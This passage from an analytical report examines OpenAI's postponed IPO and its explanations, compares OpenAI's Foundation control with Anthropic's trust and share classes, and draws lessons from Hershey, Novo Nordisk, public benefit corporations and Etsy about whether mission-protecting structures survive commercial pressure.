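Altman also used the delay to defend OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". He said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that the present moment was "kind of why" it had put up with the structure for so long.

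Earlier explanations were mostly about money:

| Date in 2026 | Explanation | Who gave it | When OpenAI should list if this was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion | Press reports | When public investors will pay that much |
| 25 June | SpaceX's shares had tumbled after its IPO | *The New York Times* | When the market for new technology shares improves |
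| 19 August | The date depended on growth | Friar, to employees | When revenue is growing reliably |
| 11 September | Safety and alignment work came first | Altman, on the record | When that work has made enough progress |

SpaceX raised $85 billion, and its shares jumped at first, valuing it at $1.8 trillion, before they fell. That fall would worry any large company about to sell shares. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Friar, OpenAI's CFO, was more optimistic and left open a listing before 2027 if growth held up.

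Safety is unlikely to have been OpenAI's original reason for leaning toward a delay, because the events that made safety urgent that summer only became known later. *The New York Times* reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the Hugging Face test two days later, and the company disclosed its responsibility for the breach on 21 July. It slowed the development of Astra in August. The public alarm in September came after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in the week of Altman's interview.

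Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, also noted that the explanation had changed while the date stayed the same, but that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. Stan's article places Friar's meeting before the June reports, but it took place in August. The correct order is slightly better for Altman, because on 19 August Friar still left room for a 2026 listing, and Altman ruled one out just over three weeks later. Safety could have been the reason for that final change.

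OpenAI's later behavior helps to distinguish between the explanations. A fixed target of $1 trillion does not explain much, because by the end of September OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It may still have doubted that the stock market would pay that much. The private round then fell short even at $1.25 trillion, which is consistent with OpenAI waiting for a better market. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that people familiar with the round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, which suggests that OpenAI had postponed its plan without changing it.

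The growth explanation fits well too. OpenAI's revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter, when Anthropic's overtook it for the first time. Those would have been the latest results available to investors in an early autumn IPO. By waiting until 2027, OpenAI could show investors the third quarter's growth of nearly 50%, and perhaps another good quarter after it.

If safety was the main reason, OpenAI should have been willing to accept other commercial costs too. There is some evidence that it was. Altman told employees that same week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he told *Fortune* that it had discussed pauses as its models reached new levels of ability. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and on 10 September, the day before the interview, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms, as Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s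 IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

OpenAI is also not known to have named any safety goal it must meet before listing. By 1 December it expected an IPO in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). California had sued the company over its safety practices two weeks earlier. OpenAI may have made enough progress in private to justify the date, but it has not explained what changed.

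Most likely, OpenAI favored a 2027 listing in June for financial reasons and became firmer about it in September because of safety. The two reasons overlap. If OpenAI had listed that autumn, it would have had to sell shares while explaining the Hugging Face breach and California's investigation, and investors would probably have paid less. An executive who cared only about the share price could honestly have called that an ill-advised time to list.

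Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, was mildly skeptical and wondered whether apocalyptic fears were easier to talk about than present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were waiting for a chance to sell. The delay hurt them, but many would have preferred waiting to selling at a poor price, so the postponement is a poor example of a decision against shareholders' interests.

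The delay isn't strong evidence that OpenAI's structure works either, since any private company can postpone an IPO without a charity in charge. Altman's suggestion that OpenAI could do its safety work better while private is more revealing. If he meant that shareholders would interfere with that work, he was accepting part of the case against listing. The structure he praised would remain after an IPO, and if it fully protected safety decisions, the company would have less reason to wait.

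Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation appears to have said whether the Foundation's board took part in the decision to postpone. The postponement did not require the board's consent, because none of its known vetoes covers a delay. The nine people who sit on both boards presumably knew about the delay, but they may have discussed it only as directors of the company.

This gap weakens Altman's defense of the structure. If the structure mattered to the decision, the Foundation's board or its Safety and Security Committee should have had some part in it, such as advising that the company was not ready. OpenAI could use its overdue annual report on the mission to explain who made the decision and what advice they received.

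The first half of 2027 could provide a better test. If investors were willing to value OpenAI at well over $1 trillion and revenue were still growing quickly, the financial reasons for waiting would be gone. If the committee still thought important safety work was unfinished, a further delay would be much stronger evidence that safety came first.

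## What Anthropic and other listed companies with a mission show

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, listed on 19 November 2026 with a structure that prevents public shareholders from choosing its board. It is the closest comparison for a listed OpenAI, but it has traded for only two weeks, which is too short to show much about how its safeguards would hold up under pressure. Hershey, Novo Nordisk and Etsy have much longer records, though none sells anything as dangerous as an advanced AI model.

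### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance profit against other interests. Anthropic said it added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond the company and wanted its directors to have the right incentives when making them.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, with no claim on profits. These shares let it elect and remove a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote,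 after notifying the board's nominating committee.

The founders effectively elect the other three directors. Just before the IPO, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

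The trust's right to elect a majority protects the mission only if the trust uses it. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors on 7 October, the trust had filled three of its four seats. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

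Accounts of how the trust could lose its power differ. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trust, with the required majority rising over time. But loops found no such provision in the pre-IPO certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's consent before its Class T stock could become ordinary stock. The failsafe was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

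In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees receive their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. The three accounts cover different documents from different dates, so they may all be correct.

If Mowshowitz is right, the people who run and staff the company can overrule the trust. This is a sensible protection against a terrible mistake by the trustees, but it is much less reassuring if the trust's directors want to hold back a model that the founders and staff want to sell. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and still forced the charity's board to back down. Anthropic's employees might be able to do something similar by voting, though only with the founders' support.

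Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees serving in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to choose directors, but unlike Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

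### What Anthropic told investors about mission and profit

Anthropic's filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its cover page states that directors must weigh the public benefit along with shareholders' financial interests. Anyone who bought the shares therefore had notice that the board might lawfully accept lower returns.

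Mowshowitz was less impressed by how the filing treats safety. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He did not expect Anthropic to slow down unless its rivals did too.

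Companies usually overstate dangers in the risk factors section of a filing, because a clear warning protects them from later lawsuits. If Anthropic kept the subject short even there, it probably wanted to look like a normal company to investors. OpenAI will face the same temptation when it describes the safety clause, which is stricter than anything Anthropic is known to have.

In the *Fortune* commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a practical concern for Anthropic because Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic could therefore lose some of its financing as well as sales during a long pause, and the trust's right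 to elect directors would not change its contract with Google.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI, under its current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The trust elects four of seven; the founders effectively elect three | The Foundation elects all of them |
| Who chooses the controlling body's members | The existing trustees | The Foundation's existing directors |
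| The controlling body's financial stake | None | About 22% of the shares, plus the warrant |
| Overlap with the company's board | The trust is a separate body | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balancing, with no known exception | The mission only |
| The controlling body's power over a release | Indirect, through the directors it elects | The Safety and Security Committee can halt it |
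| Who can overrule the controlling body | The founders and employees together, on one reading | No shareholder vote can |
| Public supervision | No charity for an attorney general to supervise | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Anthropic's trustees have weaker powers than OpenAI's Foundation but fewer reasons to hesitate over delaying a model's release. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, the trustees would lose nothing, and they would not be reviewing a decision they had made as company directors. But they could not order the delay directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could advise the board or replace the directors they had elected, but by then the model might already be on sale.

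Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, its two members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. The committee is the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but its members are company directors who must balance profit against the mission.

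OpenAI has promised more than Anthropic on ordinary governance. Anthropic counts as a controlled company, and KSL reported that it is using the exemption that comes with that status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. OpenAI's agreement with California allows only independent directors on OpenAI's nominating committee.

According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement. The key difference was that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Their comparison came before Anthropic's public filing, so it may not describe the current rules. The power to end the trust helps investors if the controlling body becomes incompetent, but it weakens the mission if investors would use it to escape a costly safety decision.

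### The share sale

Another worry in the Fortune article was that OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general for easier terms if its structure kept it from listing at a reasonable price. Anthropic's sale is the best available evidence on whether investors will accept such a structure.

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, for about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic announced that the banks managing the sale had bought another 147 million shares, which raised the total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately. Zinner reported that Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to the shareholders who sold.

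The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to the Associated Press. They fell about 8% on the second day, closing at $88.91. They dropped below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, Forlini reported in the December story on OpenAI's revenue.

High demand for Anthropic's shares does not show that its mission is protected. A share price reflects everything investors expect, and most of that concerns growth. If investors see a one in ten chance that a safety decision will someday destroy 20% of the company's value, they should pay 2% less for the shares, and nobody could detect that discount in a stock that moves 8% in a day. Demand would also be high if investors thought the board would always choose profit.

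Some of the demand was not new money either. Zinner explained that Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion came out of financing the two companies had already agreed to provide on certain conditions. These buyers also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so they gain from its growth in ways that ordinary shareholders don't.

The sale does show that investors will buy a large amount of stock without any real say over the board. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the shares. Any such discount did not prevent the sale from becoming the largest IPO on record. Shares with weak voting rights have also become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45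 years.

This weakens, but does not refute, any argument that OpenAI must give up its Class N stock to list. Anthropic had a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter. Investors may tolerate an unusual structure more easily in a company that nearly breaks even. Anthropic's investors also bought shares knowing that its founders, who own a lot of ordinary stock, would keep most of the general votes, whereas OpenAI's controlling shareholder is a charity.

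### Whether OpenAI would be the first

Aguilar and Bracy told investors that no charity of the Foundation's kind had ever taken public a company it controls. Hershey, the American chocolate maker, is a counterexample if the claim is read broadly. In 1918 Milton Hershey put his shares in a charitable trust for the school he had founded for orphan boys. The company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1927, with the trust in control. The Danish insulin maker Novo listed in Copenhagen in 1974 under the control of the Novo Foundation.

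The Hershey example probably supports a narrower claim, that it shows investors what it is like to own shares alongside a charity that wants income. The Hershey school needs money from the chocolate company, but making chocolate doesn't itself educate or endanger orphans. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, is about what the company itself builds. The Hershey example therefore doesn't show what happens when the charity has to stop the company from selling its main product.

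### Hershey's abandoned sale

In 2002 the Hershey trust held about 31% of the Hershey company's stock and 77% of its votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in the company, so the trust's board decided to diversify by selling control. News of the plan broke in late July, and residents of the town of Hershey were furious because a buyer might close factories.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court and by early September had an injunction that temporarily blocked a sale. The chewing gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion anyway. On 17 September the trust's board voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, and most of its members had left by the end of the year.

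The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost in a 2008 event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement predicted from the wider market. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale, over 25% more than predicted. They fell to $65.00 after the trust abandoned the sale, a drop of nearly 12% relative to the prediction. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust.

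The study does not put a value on the jobs and the town that Fisher said he was protecting. Part of the rise may also reflect what Hershey's brands were worth to a rival, rather than poor management by the trust. Still, Fisher's job as attorney general was to protect the charity, and he probably left it poorer.

For OpenAI, the case suggests that an attorney general can stop a charity from selling control, and can do it within about six weeks. The OpenAI Foundation's 21 days of notice would allow less time, but Fisher acted before there was any deal to review. The case is less encouraging about motives, because Fisher had to please voters and wanted to save a local employer. A future attorney general of California might defend OpenAI's mission just as hard, or might care more about keeping a huge employer in the state.

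The trust also lost the chance to spread its risk, because it controlled the company through shares with extra votes and would have given up control by selling most of them. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock means it does not have to choose between spreading its risk and keeping control.

### Novo Nordisk and research on foundation owners

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the shares had lost more than half their value in little over a year, the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors. The board's chair and six other directors announced they would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates in November, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company.

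So a foundation with less than a third of the shares can replace most of a large listed company's board within weeks. This foundation did so because the business was losing ground to a competitor, and other shareholders might well have wanted the same change. Its control made the board independent of those shareholders, but the foundation still cared about profit. The OpenAI Foundation has the same kind of power and, with about 22% of the company, a similar reason to care about financial results.

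Researchers have compared Denmark's many foundation-owned companies, such as Novo Nordisk, with other firms. In a 2018 study, Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn used Danish company data to test whether foundations are long-term owners. They found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other firms. According to an often-quoted figure from this line of research, foundation-owned companies have about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10% for others.

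Ownership alone can't explain a gap that large. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundation-owned group starts with stronger firms. A public regulator also supervises Danish foundations, and their purposes often include the company's prosperity. The finding makes it plausible that a charity would be a patient owner of OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would be safer, since a company can plan decades ahead and still sell a harmful product.

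Another Danish result is more relevant to OpenAI's overlapping boards. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", or how separate the people who run the foundation are from those who run the company. Companies with greater distance did better financially. One explanation is that foundation directors who do not help manage a company judge it more objectively.

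This is a correlation, and it might arise because a well-run foundation both keeps its distance and chooses good managers. But the correlation undermines OpenAI's argument that shared directors are needed to keep the business and the mission aligned. If the same pattern held at OpenAI, having more directors who served only the Foundation would benefit shareholders as well as the mission.

### Listed public benefit corporations

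Before Anthropic's IPO, the largest listed PBC was the software company Veeva Systems, worth about $40 billion. Veeva was already public when it became a PBC in 2021, and its shareholders approved the change almost unanimously. Other listed PBCs include the insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms.

These companies show that stock markets accept the legal form, but they are weak evidence about missions that reduce profit. Vital Farms keeps its hens on pasture, and customers pay extra for that, so its mission helps sell eggs. An AI company whose board holds back a finished model for safety earns no such premium, at least not immediately.

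A company can also drop PBC status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has required only the board's approval and a simple majority of the voting shares, down from two thirds. A listed PBC without a controlling shareholder therefore keeps its mission only as long as its investors want it. OpenAI's mission is much better protected, because the company needs the Foundation's consent to change the part of its certificate that states it.

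### Etsy's change of course

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a common warning about taking a company with a mission public. It listed in April 2015 at $16 a share, promising to balance profit with its values. It was a certified B Corporation, meaning that a private nonprofit, B Lab, had approved its social and environmental practices. The shares nearly doubled on the first day, then fell to less than half the offer price within a year.

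In May 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly demanded that the company cut costs and consider options including a sale. The same day, Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman and announced layoffs. With a second round in June, it cut more than a fifth of its staff. The new management also broke up the team that looked after Etsy's social and environmental commitments.

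Etsy gave up its certification that November rather than become a PBC, as B Lab would have required. So Etsy never had the legal form that OpenAI has. Its directors owed their duties to an ordinary corporation, and the certification gave them no legal reason to refuse the fund's demands.

PBC status might not have saved the old strategy. Etsy's shareholders would still have elected its directors, and a board with a falling share price would still have feared losing their votes. The balancing duty would have let directors resist shareholders without making them want to. Etsy's costs had also been growing quickly, so Silverman's cuts might have been right even for a company devoted to its sellers. Sales growth recovered, and the share price rose many times over. In 2019 Etsy began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries, which suggests it kept the parts of its mission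 it could afford.

The Foundation would prevent an activist fund from threatening OpenAI's board with an election, the way one could at Etsy. Etsy's falling share price and rising costs are more relevant to OpenAI, because Etsy's board changed course in response to them before any shareholder vote, and OpenAI's certificate doesn't address either.

### The argument that structure makes no difference

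These companies differ widely in legal form, but commercial needs strongly influenced most of them in the end. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), which the AI Now Institute published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, concludes that the leading AI companies all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest.

Lévesque compares companies that state similar missions but have different structures. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI has been a charity, then a charity with a capped-profit subsidiary, and now a PBC. Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. Lévesque describes these structures, assesses each company's practices and then looks for ways to enforce the missions. OpenAI's changes are especially useful because they allow a comparison within one company.

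The report attributes the common outcome to the cost of AI. Companies must keep raising money to train and run their models, and they still struggle to make a profit. Lévesque cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque also doubts that any of the companies has the right incentives to put humanity first when that would hurt its finances.

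OpenAI's history supports this well, since it changed its structure in both 2019 and 2025 because it needed capital. Anthropic's founders chose a PBC and a trust because they similarly distrusted commercial incentives, and their company is now listed and has roughly $900 billion of computing commitments.

But examples of each company choosing money aren't enough to show that structure makes little difference. Suppose a conventional company puts profit first in 95 of 100 hard decisions, and one controlled by a strong charity does so in 70. An observer would find plenty of damning cases at both, and would miss that 25 more decisions went the other way at the second. Many of those might never become public, because companies don't usually announce products that their boards refused to build.

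Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of structure from other factors. All three compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. If Alphabet can pay for AI from its advertising profits, it might be more cautious than OpenAI despite its weaker legal commitment. A good structure could then look useless only because the company that had it was short of cash.

The two delays that the Safety and Security Committee requested may be exceptions to the pattern. A clearer exception came in May 2025, when OpenAI reversed its plan and kept the charity in control, although investors had wanted a simpler company. It did so after talks with two attorneys general, who had legal power over the charity that they would not have had over a conventional company. The structure made a difference because officials outside OpenAI were willing to enforce it.
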